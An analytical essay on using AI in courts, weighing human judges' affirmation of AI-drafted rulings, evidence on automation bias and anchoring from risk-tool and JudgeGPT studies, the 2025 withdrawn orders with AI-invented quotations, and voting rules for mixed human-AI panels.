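Judges sometimes change the law when they decide that an old rule no longer makes sense. In her essay on "cyborg justice", Rebecca Crootof warns that combining human judges with AI may make such changes harder. She argues that turning a rule into software gives it a new kind of permanence, which adds to the caution that judge-made law already has. She calls the result technological-legal lock-in.

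The invoice dispute shows how lock-in might develop. Suppose courts have enforced seven-day complaint terms strictly for decades, and some judges now think these terms unfair to small businesses. A system built on past rulings drafts every judgment the old way. A judge who wants a different result has to reject the draft and write her own reasons while other files wait. Some judges won't bother, so there are fewer new precedents, and the court has little reason to change the system when it next updates it from recent rulings.

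One reply is that stability has value, because businesses rely on contract terms meaning what they meant last year. Another is that software can change too fast. A single update could change overnight how every court in a country treats the seven-day term, without any judgment explaining why. Crootof also wrote in 2019, before today's language models, which can generate arguments for abandoning a precedent. That reduces the technical obstacle, but someone still has to ask for those arguments.

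Affirmation leaves the power to change the law with human judges, but it doesn't ensure that they will use it. Crootof's warning applies to combined systems in general, so requiring a final human signature does not resolve it. A mixed panel has a small advantage because two human judges who agree can depart from precedent by voting, without having to reject a finished draft. If they disagree, an AI judge trained on past rulings will probably vote for the old rule, which would favour the status quo across thousands of cases.

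### A right to a better decision

Huq's reply on dignity is part of a wider case against any right to a human decision. In his 2020 article, he rejects all the main justifications for such a right. He thinks people should instead be able to demand a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

Huq argues that machine learning can be opaque and biased, but so can people. Public officials often make important decisions without giving reasons, as when the police stop someone in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. Engineers can in principle correct a biased algorithm mathematically, whereas officials' biases are hard to remove. Huq therefore argues that a person affected by a flawed tool deserves a better tool, but not necessarily a human review afterwards.

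He defines a "better" decision as one that is well calibrated and also protects due process, privacy and equality. He doesn't propose replacing officials everywhere at once, and he concedes that machines may be worse at choosing between fundamental values.

Coglianese agrees with Huq and adds evidence from business. eBay offers its customers an automated system for resolving disputes, and people who have used it are more inclined to return to the site than people who have never had a dispute. This is weak evidence about courts, because eBay's customers choose to use the site, usually have little at stake, and do not risk jail.

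Cox also objects to the better-decision argument because it assumes that the people who build or buy the system know what a better decision is. If they don't, they may pick an objective and build it in. Cox argues that this ignores how much is at stake if that objective turns out to be wrong. In the detention example, the judge could take her doubts into account and risk the less harmful mistake. A tool with a fixed cut-off of 35% applies the same threshold to every defendant, however unsure its designers were when they chose it.

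Huq's argument supports using a mixed panel for a type of case only if the panel would decide those cases better than either AI alone or human judges alone. On his view, requiring a human judge to affirm the AI's output would also be a mistake wherever human overrides made decisions worse.

### Volokh's test

Volokh thinks courts should evaluate an AI judge's results and ignore the process that produced them. In his test, a computer and about ten average human performers do the same ten or so tasks. A panel of experts then assesses the work without knowing which of it came from the computer. The computer passes if it does at least as well as the average human. It does not have to match the best judges, because most judges are ordinary. An AI candidate for the US Supreme Court would face a harder comparison, with the experienced appeal judges who usually get the job.

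The experts would assess legal opinions by how persuasive they are. Volokh reasons that a program able to write persuasive arguments for each side could also decide the case by picking the most persuasive one. He expects AI judges to write full opinions explaining their rulings, since a result without reasons would not be credible.

Volokh argues that human affirmation can serve as a trial period for an AI system. A court first uses the system to draft opinions for judges to review. If the drafts consistently persuade judges to adopt them, he argues, it makes sense to promote the system and let it decide cases itself.

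The weak point is how the court would measure persuasion. Judges may adopt drafts because the reasoning convinces them, or because they are busy and the text looks competent. A 95% adoption rate could result from either. Volokh's blind comparison is better evidence, provided the experts don't simply sign off on drafts as a busy judge might.

Persuasive writing can also rest on wrong facts. An expert who saw only the café draft might find its account of the seven-day term convincing, because nothing in the draft reveals the missing email. Volokh recognises that fact-finding needs a different test, and the facts matter most in the invoice case.

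Comparing average performance also leaves out whether the same errors recur across courts. Ten average judges tend to make different mistakes, but one AI system used in every court could repeat the same mistake thousands of times and would give dishonest parties a single target. Volokh himself considers hacking and the exploitation of glitches among the most important practical concerns.

The deeper disagreement is about what a judgment is for. A blind test measures nearly everything that matters if the purpose is to give the parties a correct and well-explained result. But the parties may also be entitled to have someone work through their dispute and take responsibility for the conclusion, and assessing the finished text can't show whether anyone did.

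Sir Geoffrey Vos has suggested that the limit will depend largely on what the public accepts. In a 2023 speech, as head of civil justice in England and Wales, he said people were unlikely ever to accept machine decisions on intensely personal matters such as the welfare of children. He thought they might gain confidence in machine decisions on commercial and compensation claims sooner than many expected. He wanted the parties to know which decisions a machine had made and to be able to appeal to a human judge. If he is right, requiring a judge's approval may be temporary in a case like the café's but would last in family cases.

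### Is assistance safer than delegation?

Many legal scholars argue that AI cannot replace a judge and conclude that it may safely assist one. This conclusion seems cautious, and part of its appeal may be that it lies in the middle. Shoppers offered cheap, mid-priced and expensive versions of a product often choose the mid-priced one, and a human judge with AI support looks like a similar compromise between no AI and full automation.

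Critics of this view say that assistance can be more dangerous than openly letting AI decide. Their argument has four steps:

1. Courts bring in a human judge because the AI system is not reliable enough to decide alone.
2. Checking a machine's reasoning is a different skill from judging. People tend to assume that a machine thinks as they do, which makes its stranger mistakes hard to see, and their attention and skills decline as they come to depend on it.
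3. A judge who cannot check the output properly will end up adopting it, so the AI system decides the case in practice.
4. Because everyone believes that a judge is checking, the court accepts a tool that it would never have trusted to decide alone.

The third step depends on how judges behave, which experiments and court data can test. The fourth is a political prediction that seems plausible. A legislature asked to let software decide small claims would demand extensive testing. A court that buys the same software as a "drafting assistant" might demand much less, although the EU's AI Act is meant to prevent this by treating such a tool as high-risk.

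Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, reaches a related conclusion about that Act. Some courts may expect the judges who use a high-risk system to oversee it as well, by reviewing each output and deciding whether to override, disregard or follow it. Banks considers the skills, motives and biases that judges bring to this work, finds the task too big for them alone, and proposes a different way of including them in oversight.

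The critics propose dividing the work by task. Courts would hand some jobs over to AI completely, once they had tested the tool for each job. These would be jobs that don't need a judge's training, such as transcribing a hearing, sorting documents or removing names from a finished judgment. Other jobs would stay entirely with the judge. When the AI's work can't be separated from the judge's, as when AI drafts reasons for a judge to edit, the court would have to choose openly between the AI and the judge, even if that meant banning AI from the job. A milder proposal would let a court use AI in serious decisions only after the court had published a written justification, with evidence that the planned human oversight works.

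This argument refutes the assumption that a human signature makes any use of AI safe. But it doesn't prove that assistance is generally worse than delegation. A judge can avoid most of the problems by reading the file and deciding before she opens the draft, though she saves less time that way.

A mixed panel spares human judges from having to supervise a machine or find the flaw in its draft, if they reach their own conclusions before they see the AI judge's vote. But it still gives humans and AI the same task instead of dividing the work by task, and it lets AI settle some of the cases in which people disagree, which are often the ones that most need judgment.

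### Reasons that depend on facts and legal detail

Supporters of affirmation also expect it to catch errors, earn public trust and make someone accountable. Its value for catching errors depends on how often judges notice an AI system's mistakes and how often they replace a correct output with a wrong one. Trust depends on what people think once they know how the court used AI. Accountability depends on who can discipline the judge, sue the supplier or reverse the judgment, which varies between legal systems.

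## Does affirmation catch errors and earn trust?

Evidence is mixed on whether a judge's approval catches an AI system's errors. Reviewers who know a case from other sources catch some mistakes, and judges often reject risk scores, but not necessarily the inaccurate ones. There is much less evidence about judges who review text written by a language model. Approval earns trust more easily, perhaps too easily, because people in experiments rate a decision that a judge barely reviewed about as fair as one that a judge made alone.

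### How review goes wrong

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias can produce. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not point it out, as when the judge signs the café's £4,800 judgment without finding the joiner's email. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it, as a judge would if she detained the 22-year-old because of his score without considering the hospital letter.

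Some people have the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, and stop using a system after they see it make a mistake, even if it is still more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks with a checkable answer, such as reading cockpit instruments or diagnosing a patient, and algorithm aversion in predictions about what people will do. If courts follow the same pattern, judges will tend to distrust risk scores and to trust drafts too much, because a draft makes claims that can be checked, such as whether an email is in the file. We could then infer little about how judges treat drafts from evidence that they resist risk scores.

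*Anchoring* is a pull towards the first figure or answer a person sees. Judges are susceptible to it, and the anchor doesn't have to come from a machine or even make sense. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite several experiments, including one by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), who asked German legal professionals to roll dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. The researchers had fixed the dice. Participants who rolled a nine chose about eight months on average, and those who rolled a three chose about five.

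Anchoring explains why it matters whether the judge reads the draft or the file first. Suppose the judge in the invoice case starts with the draft and reads that the case depends on the seven-day term. She looks up the term and the date of the complaint, finds that both match the draft, and signs. She has checked only the points the draft covers. If she had started with the correspondence, she would have come across the email before reading the draft's account of the case.

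Reviewers can also override a system more often for some groups than for others. Suppose a risk tool recommends release for 100 White and 100 Black defendants, and a judge follows it for 80 of the White defendants but only 60 of the Black ones. The release rates then differ by 20 percentage points even though the recommendations were the same. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that found this *selective override* in Kentucky bail decisions, where judges rejected low- and moderate-risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for White ones.

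### Hotline staff who saw the wrong scores

Researchers can rarely test whether people catch a system's mistakes in serious cases, because planting false scores would be unethical. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created the conditions for such a test.

In August 2016, the county gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20 by the risk to the children involved. The staff decide which calls to investigate. When the tool puts a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labels the call a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that some of the tool's input data had been wrong, often a zero in place of the real value, so some of the scores that staff saw were too high or too low.

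De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls and compared them with the staff's decisions. Staff investigated 66% of all calls that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that should not have had it. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that deserved a higher score and around 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the calls whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the staff had recognised real risks.

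The staff paid at least some attention to the tool. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

These results are encouraging, but the nine-point difference between 66% and 57% is modest. Staff accepted more than half of the mistaken mandatory labels, although some of those calls may have deserved an investigation for other reasons. They also showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high, except among the highest scores. In a detention hearing, a score that is too high can send someone to jail needlessly.

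De-Arteaga and colleagues think the working conditions help explain the successes. Staff heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, which still held the correct data. They had learned to assess calls before the tool existed. The tool also gave them a number without an explanation. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have led staff to think they didn't need to look at the records.

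A judge with a draft judgment works under less favourable conditions. The draft comes with a fluent account of the file, which the judge could easily read instead of the file itself. New judges may also never have decided such cases without a draft. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether staff who started after the tool was introduced would have done as well.

### Judges and risk scores

Judges have also resisted some wrong recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study from Maryland, where court staff sometimes made mistakes calculating recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow those that were mistakenly too low. Because people made these mistakes, the study is more about anchoring on official advice than about trust in machines.

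In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no history of violence. It identified those whose risk was low enough for a sentence other than prison or jail. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that after the tool arrived, judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges often departed from the tool's advice, and its influence declined over the years.

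Many of those departures were not attempts to correct an error. Judges were more lenient than the tool towards young defendants. Youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more often, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves a shorter sentence. Other departures may reflect bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Black defendants tended to get longer sentences when judges in Virginia departed from the advice.

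A tool designed to be fair can still make outcomes less equal when judges follow its advice selectively. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) models this selective use in the Virginia setting. For 21 judges, combining their own decisions with the tool's advice made outcomes less equal between Black and White defendants than the judges' decisions alone. This was true of all three versions of the tool compared, including one designed to satisfy a standard test of fairness.

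The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, covering 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Only chance determined which cases came with a score, so the tool's effect is harder to confuse with other changes than in a before-and-after study. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that decisions followed the tool's recommendation 70% of the time when the score was available. Even so, the score made no significant difference to either kind of error: releasing people who then reoffended, or imposing harsher conditions on people who would not have.

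In an early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues found that the score had little effect on racial differences in the decisions but appeared to widen an existing difference between men and women.

The judge would often have made the recommended decision anyway, so the 70% agreement rate is not evidence of automation bias. Rejecting the advice in the other 30% of cases is not evidence of careful review, but it probably did little harm in this trial. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that the algorithm alone did worse than the human decisions. It mostly erred on the harsh side, recommending cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble.

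The trial followed a single judge, and a more trusting or sceptical one might have reacted differently. It was also too small to detect a modest effect. If about half the cases came with a score and about 30% of defendants in each half reoffended, chance alone could easily produce a difference of four percentage points.

The judge also saw the score in only some cases, and she might have come to rely on it more if she had seen it every time. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models this possibility. In one version, a judge becomes more responsive to a tool's advice as she receives it in a larger share of her cases. A trial that gives advice in half of the cases would then underestimate the effect of giving it in all of them. Because this is a mathematical model, it identifies a possible bias in such trials but doesn't measure its size.

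Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk tools have had at most a modest effect on judges, and that the evidence does not suggest judges over-rely on them. Laboratory studies had similar results. In one, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing a tool's advice. In another, the advice made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the tool alone.

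The review also covers a study of 62 bail judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people when the case involved aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult, which were relevant facts that the tool lacked. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which the tool also lacked but which is a poor predictor of whether someone will miss court or reoffend.

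Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion is reasonable for the tools they studied. They reviewed research on risk assessment from 2010 to 2025, nearly all of it American, and left out software that drafts documents. Most of the tools were older statistical scores. A judge can reject a score with a sentence of explanation, or sometimes none, but to reject a finished draft judgment she has to write another one.

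### Judges and language models

The largest test of judges using a language model took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judiciary to build an assistant called JudgeGPT. (Ferrari and colleagues, a different team, used the same title for their paper about Brazil.) The assistant searches Pakistani laws and rulings for passages relevant to a judge's question and writes an answer with references.

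The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts to three groups. The first received the assistant and training in how to use it, the second received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course. In districts with a typical share of judges from the first group, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%.

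The researchers found no sign that quality suffered. Parties appealed slightly less often, and judgments were no harder to read. An AI grader, whose assessments two Pakistani lawyers had validated, rated the judgments slightly better. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, the grader rated the trained judges' rulings better in 59% of head-to-head comparisons, against 42% for judges without the assistant.

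None of these measures shows how often judges caught the assistant's mistakes. A judgment that ignores the joiner's email can still seem clear, well organised and persuasive to a grader that has never seen the file. The café might not appeal, since only £1,200 is at stake and an appeal costs money. The trial is good evidence that courts can save time with a language model without any obvious loss of quality, but weak evidence about whether judges catch its errors.

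The training consisted of six 90-minute lectures on which tasks suited the assistant and how to check its answers. It seems to have changed when judges used the assistant. The Decoder reports that trained judges were more likely to decide the case themselves and then use the assistant to write up their reasoning. They asked it fewer broad legal questions, whose answers are harder to check, and used it more for editing and summarising. In about a fifth of all requests, judges asked the assistant to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning on its own.

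JudgeGPT ran on GPT-4, a 2023 model. Newer models invent fewer sources, which should leave fewer errors for judges to catch. But rarer errors may be harder to catch, because a judge who has approved 200 sound drafts in a row has little reason to expect a fault in the next one.

### Two orders withdrawn in 2025

In two American cases, federal judges issued rulings that contained AI-made errors. In June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss an investor lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A lawyer for the company wrote to him that the opinion contained quotations that did not appear in the cited cases and misreported the outcomes of some of them. Neals withdrew the opinion in July.

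The same month, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. The original order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October 2025, both judges explained what had happened. Neals wrote that a law student interning for him had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to help draft the order. Both said the court had issued the text before their usual review. Wingate now has a second clerk check every draft and requires a printed copy of each case it cites.

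If the letters are accurate, nobody carried out the full check in these cases, so they are not examples of a judge checking a draft and missing the errors. They do show which errors other people are likely to find. The lawyers could compare a published quotation with its source, but not the final text with an AI draft they had never seen.

These were probably not the only chambers using AI. In late 2025, researchers surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges, and 112 (22%) replied. More than 60% of those had used generative AI in their judicial work, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* reports that only 1.8% (two judges) said they used it to "make decisions" and 4.5% (five judges) to "inform decisions". The low response rate means the survey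 gives only a rough picture. Judges can also report only the use they know about, and Neals's intern, for example, used AI without asking him.

### Green's critique of human oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that governments should stop treating human oversight as a solution to the faults of algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials remain free to reject an algorithm's advice, and others require "meaningful" human input.

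Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. They struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy, they follow bad advice and reject good advice, and they can add their own biases. The second is that ineffective oversight gives false reassurance, the same danger that critics of AI assistance see in a judge's signature. Vendors and agencies can also blame the human reviewer when something goes wrong, but false reassurance is a problem even if nobody is blamed.

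He wants agencies to justify both the tool and its oversight with evidence, and the public or its representatives to review that justification before an agency uses the tool. He does not recommend removing the human and letting the algorithm decide.

The Allegheny County results are the best evidence against Green's first objection, because staff there caught errors in real cases under ordinary working conditions. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people who are free to override a machine can protect the public from its faults, and that full automation would have removed that protection. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review is further evidence against the objection, since judges who override a tool this often are clearly not following it blindly.

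Green could accept both findings. The hotline staff had separate access to the facts, time to use it, and years of practice. A court that adopts a drafting tool to save time may provide none of these. The frequent overrides support Green at least as much as his critics, because he objects partly that people override for poor reasons. He and his critics therefore disagree less than it first appears. Oversight can work under some conditions, and Green's proposal would require a court to show that it has met them.

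### Do people trust a reviewed decision?

Researchers usually measure trust in court decisions by asking about *procedural fairness*, whether the process was fair, whatever one thinks of the result. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people rate AI judges as less fair than human ones, and called the difference the "human-AI fairness gap".

The gap was fairly small. Human judges scored an average of 4.4 on a seven-point scale and AI judges just under 4, according to the news site Innovation Origins. An AI judge that held a hearing and gave understandable decisions did as well as a human judge who did neither. The preference for human judges seemed to come mostly from a belief that they are more accurate and consider cases more thoroughly.

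In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) then tested whether human review closes the gap. Across two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decision-maker was a human, an algorithm, or, as in the affirmation design, a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Neither experiment included a panel on which an AI judge votes.

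Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025) describes an earlier version of the research, with more than 4,800 observations, in which the human judge did either a thorough or a brief review. Participants rated the algorithm alone as less fair than the human alone. Adding a human reviewer closed this gap completely, even when the review was brief.

This is surprising given the earlier study. If people prefer human judges because they expect them to be thorough, a judge who is plainly not thorough should get less credit. Participants may have taken a judge's presence as a sign of care and paid little attention to what the judge did. They may also have cared most about who had the power to say no.

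In the published version, human review fully closed the gap between human and AI judges for White participants and for conservatives, but only partly for Black liberals. In the earlier version, Black participants also saw a smaller difference between human and AI judges to begin with. Perhaps people who expect less from human judges find human review less reassuring, but this is a guess.

A smaller experiment had a similar result. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, gave 264 people a legal decision and told them it came from a human, an AI system or both together. Participants rated the AI decision as less fair in its procedure and in how it treated the people involved, but they rated the joint decision much like the human one. If the groups were equal in size, each had only 88 people, too few to rule out a modest difference between the joint and human decisions.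 The result is therefore useful mainly as support for the larger study.

These participants were judging someone else's case, and none of them stood to lose money or go to jail. A defendant who learns that his judge spent two minutes on the file may be less forgiving than a stranger who reads about it online. The participants were also reacting to a description of the process, so their ratings don't measure how people would react after a serious mistake became public.

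### Human-washing

Chen and colleagues warn that their results create a risk of *human-washing*, in which nominal human oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", which means making a business look less harmful to the environment than it is.

Human-washing can arise without anyone deceiving the public. Suppose two courts use the same software to draft judgments in small claims. Judges in the first court spend 40 minutes on each draft, and judges in the second spend two minutes. If the public thinks both courts are equally fair, the first gains no trust from its extra work, while the second decides many more cases with the same budget. A ministry that compares them on cost and public confidence will prefer the second court. The judges there may all believe they are checking properly, since they rarely find anything wrong.

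This is Green's second objection applied to a single court. It also means a court cannot use public confidence to show that its judges review drafts well, because confidence would probably be just as high if they didn't.

Public trust has value of its own because people are more willing to obey courts they consider fair. If the software is accurate, a brief review does no harm, but the accuracy justifies the trust and the signature adds little. The court should then publish evidence of that accuracy.

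### Better ways to review

Four practices would make affirmation more than a formality. Researchers have not properly tested any of them in courts, so each rests on related evidence.

The best-supported measure is for the judge to record her own view before she sees the AI system's. In the invoice case, she would have to read the file and enter a provisional result, such as "£3,600, because the joiner accepted the late complaint", before she could open the draft. The research on anchoring gives strong reason to expect this to help, and the trained judges in Pakistan moved in this direction though no rule required it.

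Recording a view first also makes anchoring measurable. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, defines anchoring as a systematic shift from the doctor's unaided estimate towards the AI system's figure. Without the unaided estimate, nobody could tell whether a doctor had agreed with the AI system or given way to it. A court could likewise compare a judge's first view with her final decision. Judges will still shift towards the AI system's view, and some of those shifts will be improvements. The main drawback is still the time it takes to read the file first.

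A court could also plant errors in some drafts, for example by removing a reference to an important email, and count how many the judges notice. Airport security does something similar when software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The court would have to keep every altered draft from reaching the parties, or use only closed cases.

The Allegheny County fault shows how much such a test can reveal, but there is no comparable evidence that regular testing makes judges more alert. A court should also pool results across many judges before drawing conclusions, because a judge who catches 14 errors out of 20 could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

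Publishing override rates is cheaper, and a court that logs its use of AI, as Brazilian courts must, could record most of the necessary data automatically. If a court's judges changed nothing of substance in 5,000 drafts, either the software is extremely good or the judges aren't checking its work. A moderate rate is harder to interpret, because the Wisconsin judge's 30% and the overrides in Virginia could each include both good and bad decisions. Breaking the rates down by type of case and by race would help show whether judges override the software selectively.

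De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias. This gives some indirect support for publishing rates. Publishing them only for whole courts would make it harder for managers to pressure individual judges.

The fourth practice is to protect judges' review time. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite studies that link time pressure and complex tasks to over-reliance on automated advice, though mostly in fields such as aviation and medicine. Time pressure is also a concern in busy courts. At Brazil's average pace, a judge working an eight-hour day has less than 56 minutes for each final ruling, even if she holds no hearings and does nothing else. If a court introduces a drafting tool and then raises the number of cases each judge must close, it takes away time she could have used to find the email. A minimum time per case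 would not make her read carefully, but a court could at least keep its targets unchanged until it had measured how many errors its judges catch.

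## How would a panel of a human judge and an AI judge work?

A mixed panel avoids the problem of reviewing a finished draft, but no court is known to use one, and the published proposals do not describe one in detail. Anyone designing one would have to borrow most of the rules from courts where several people already decide together. The rule for ties matters most, because on a panel of one human and one AI judge it determines who decides the case when they disagree.

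### What scholars have proposed

Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, come closest to proposing a mixed panel. They suggest that courts could insist on "paired" decisions by a human and an AI system at the stages of a case that most threaten someone's life, liberty or property, but they give no voting rule. They also warn that a badly chosen combination could be the worst of both worlds, because keeping people involved might sacrifice the efficiency and uniformity that made AI attractive.

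In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, Hasday (2025) imagines nine AI justices, each replicating the views of one current US Supreme Court justice. They would decide cases by majority in politically mixed panels of three, and the nine human justices could then review any decision, as in an appeal. Hasday admits that this is science fiction for now. Under this plan, the human and AI justices would never vote together.

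Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean propose a "tribunal" of several AI models, with no human members, in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. All three have roles at Kleros, a company that settles disputes with randomly selected online jurors, so they have a commercial interest in panels.

Arbitration is the most likely place for a first mixed panel, because the parties choose who decides. Broyde and Mei (2024), in *Don't Kill the Baby!*, argue that the US Federal Arbitration Act already lets parties appoint an AI arbitrator if both agree. If they are right, the parties could presumably also give an AI system one of the three seats on an ordinary arbitration tribunal. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator has less authority than that, since a human issues every award. Daily Journal's *The agentic referee* cites that procedure as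 a precedent for an AI "referee" in the courts.

One English court service, Online Civil Money Claims, already lets software make a first decision alone. When a defendant admits a debt but asks for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, points out that a dissatisfied party can ask a judge to reconsider, so here too the software and the human decide one after the other.

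### Who would sit on the panel?

A panel of one human and one AI judge needs the least human time, but every disagreement is a tie. A panel of two human judges and one AI judge cannot tie on a yes-or-no question. It would suit an appeal court that already uses three judges per case, where the AI judge would replace one of the three. In a court where one judge now decides alone, as in many small claims, the three-member panel would double the human work.

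If a panel has one human judge and two AI judges that run on the same model, the AI judges will probably vote alike, which in effect gives one system two votes. Using models from different companies should make their votes more independent.

Because models cost so little compared with arbitrators, Ast and colleagues think dozens could sit on one case, like the large citizen juries of ancient Athens, and that the leanings of individual models would average out. If each model had a full vote on a mixed panel, the models would far outnumber the human judges, so they would have to share one seat and combine their decisions into a single vote.

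The method of combining predictions can change the result. Hasday gives an example in which a robot judge predicts how three human judges would rule on a motion. Two of them each have a two-thirds chance of granting it, and the third is certain to refuse. If each prediction counts as a vote, the motion succeeds by two to one. If the robot judge averages the probabilities instead, the chance of success is (2/3 + 2/3 + 0) ÷ 3 = 4/9, so the motion fails. Three models sharing a seat would also need a rule for combining their answers.

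Averaging also helps only if the models lean in different directions. Ast and colleagues gave ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 the files of 99 customer disputes with Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, along with the instructions that Kleros's human jurors had received. ChatGPT ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude in 14, and Claude's results were closer to the human jurors'. The models disagreed in at least 11 cases, but both favoured the company in the large majority of cases. If they favoured it too often, adding more models like these would not correct the error.

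### Sealed votes, discussion and the order of voting

A court could keep every vote secret until all the members had voted. That would stop the human judges from anchoring on the AI judge's answer. It would also stop the AI judge from adapting its answer to theirs, as a language model might if it saw their votes first.

Sealed votes can leave mistakes uncorrected. Suppose only one member of a three-member panel notices the email in which the joiner accepted the café's late complaint. The other two vote for £4,800, and the café loses by two to one, although a short conversation would have exposed the mistake. A better procedure would be for everyone to record a provisional vote, discuss the case, and then vote again. Like a judge's first view of a draft, the provisional votes would show whether the human judges were regularly deferring to the AI.

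AI systems can take part in such a discussion, at least in a simulation. Nordstrom's *The future of automated justice* describes an experiment at the University of North Carolina School of Law in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok acted as jurors in a real criminal case. They discussed the evidence over several rounds and changed their opinions in response to one another. But if an AI judge gives way to any confident colleague, its vote is not independent. Before giving an AI judge a vote, a court should test whether it also changes its answer when a human judge offers a bad argument.

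In German courts where citizens sit as lay judges, the law requires them to vote before the professional judges. Younger lay judges vote before older ones, and the presiding judge votes last. This order makes it easier to disagree with someone of higher standing, because that person has not yet voted.

If people tend to defer to an AI judge, the human judges should commit to their votes before they learn its vote. This order serves the purpose of the German rule, even though the AI judge would be the newest member of the bench and so might seem the natural one to vote first. The court can withhold the human judges' votes from the AI judge until it has finished.

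### Majority, unanimity and ties

Courts with several judges generally decide by majority. A panel of two could instead require unanimity, but it would need a default for when the judges disagree. In the detention case, the default could be release, so the 22-year-old would go to jail only if both judges voted to detain him. The AI judge could block his detention but could not impose it over the human judge's objection.

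The invoice case has no equally safe default. The joiner has to prove his claim, so the natural rule would be that he loses if the two judges disagree. He would then have to persuade both the human and the AI, which would be harder than persuading a single judge.

Existing courts with an even number of members have other ways to resolve a tie:

- *The lower decision stands.* If the US Supreme Court divides four to four, the judgment of the court below remains in force.
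- *The presiding judge's vote decides.* The president of the International Court of Justice has a casting vote. Some German criminal courts have two professional and two lay judges, and the presiding judge's vote breaks ties on questions that need only a simple majority.
- *Other judges hear the case again.* If an even-numbered bench of the Court of Appeal in England and Wales divides equally in a civil case, a party can have the appeal reargued before an uneven number of judges, with at least three sitting.

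Leaving the lower decision in force when the two judges disagree works only on appeal, because a trial court has no earlier judgment to keep. Even on appeal, this could go badly wrong if the AI judge runs on the same model that helped decide the case below. It would probably vote to uphold the result, and its vote alone would be enough.

If the human judge has the casting vote, the outcome is always the same as if she sat alone. Suppose she thinks the café owes £3,600. If the AI judge agrees, the café pays £3,600. If the AI judge votes for £4,800, her casting vote breaks the tie and the café still pays £3,600. If the AI judge has the casting vote instead, the human judge's vote doesn't affect the outcome.

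The AI judge may still influence the human judge before she votes. If she has to reach her own view first, an AI adviser could be more useful than a drafting tool, because a contrary vote would make her review the file again. But a court would mislead the parties if it called this a shared decision. On larger benches, the casting vote doesn't guarantee that the presiding judge prevails. If she sits with another human and two AI judges, she can still lose by three to one.

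Rehearing is the most promising way to break a tie between one human and one AI judge. If they agree, the case ends. If they disagree, a second human judge reads the file and decides between them, without knowing who voted for what. This gives the same results as a panel of two humans and one AI judge, provided all three vote independently, because the second human's vote could not change the majority when the first human and the AI agree.

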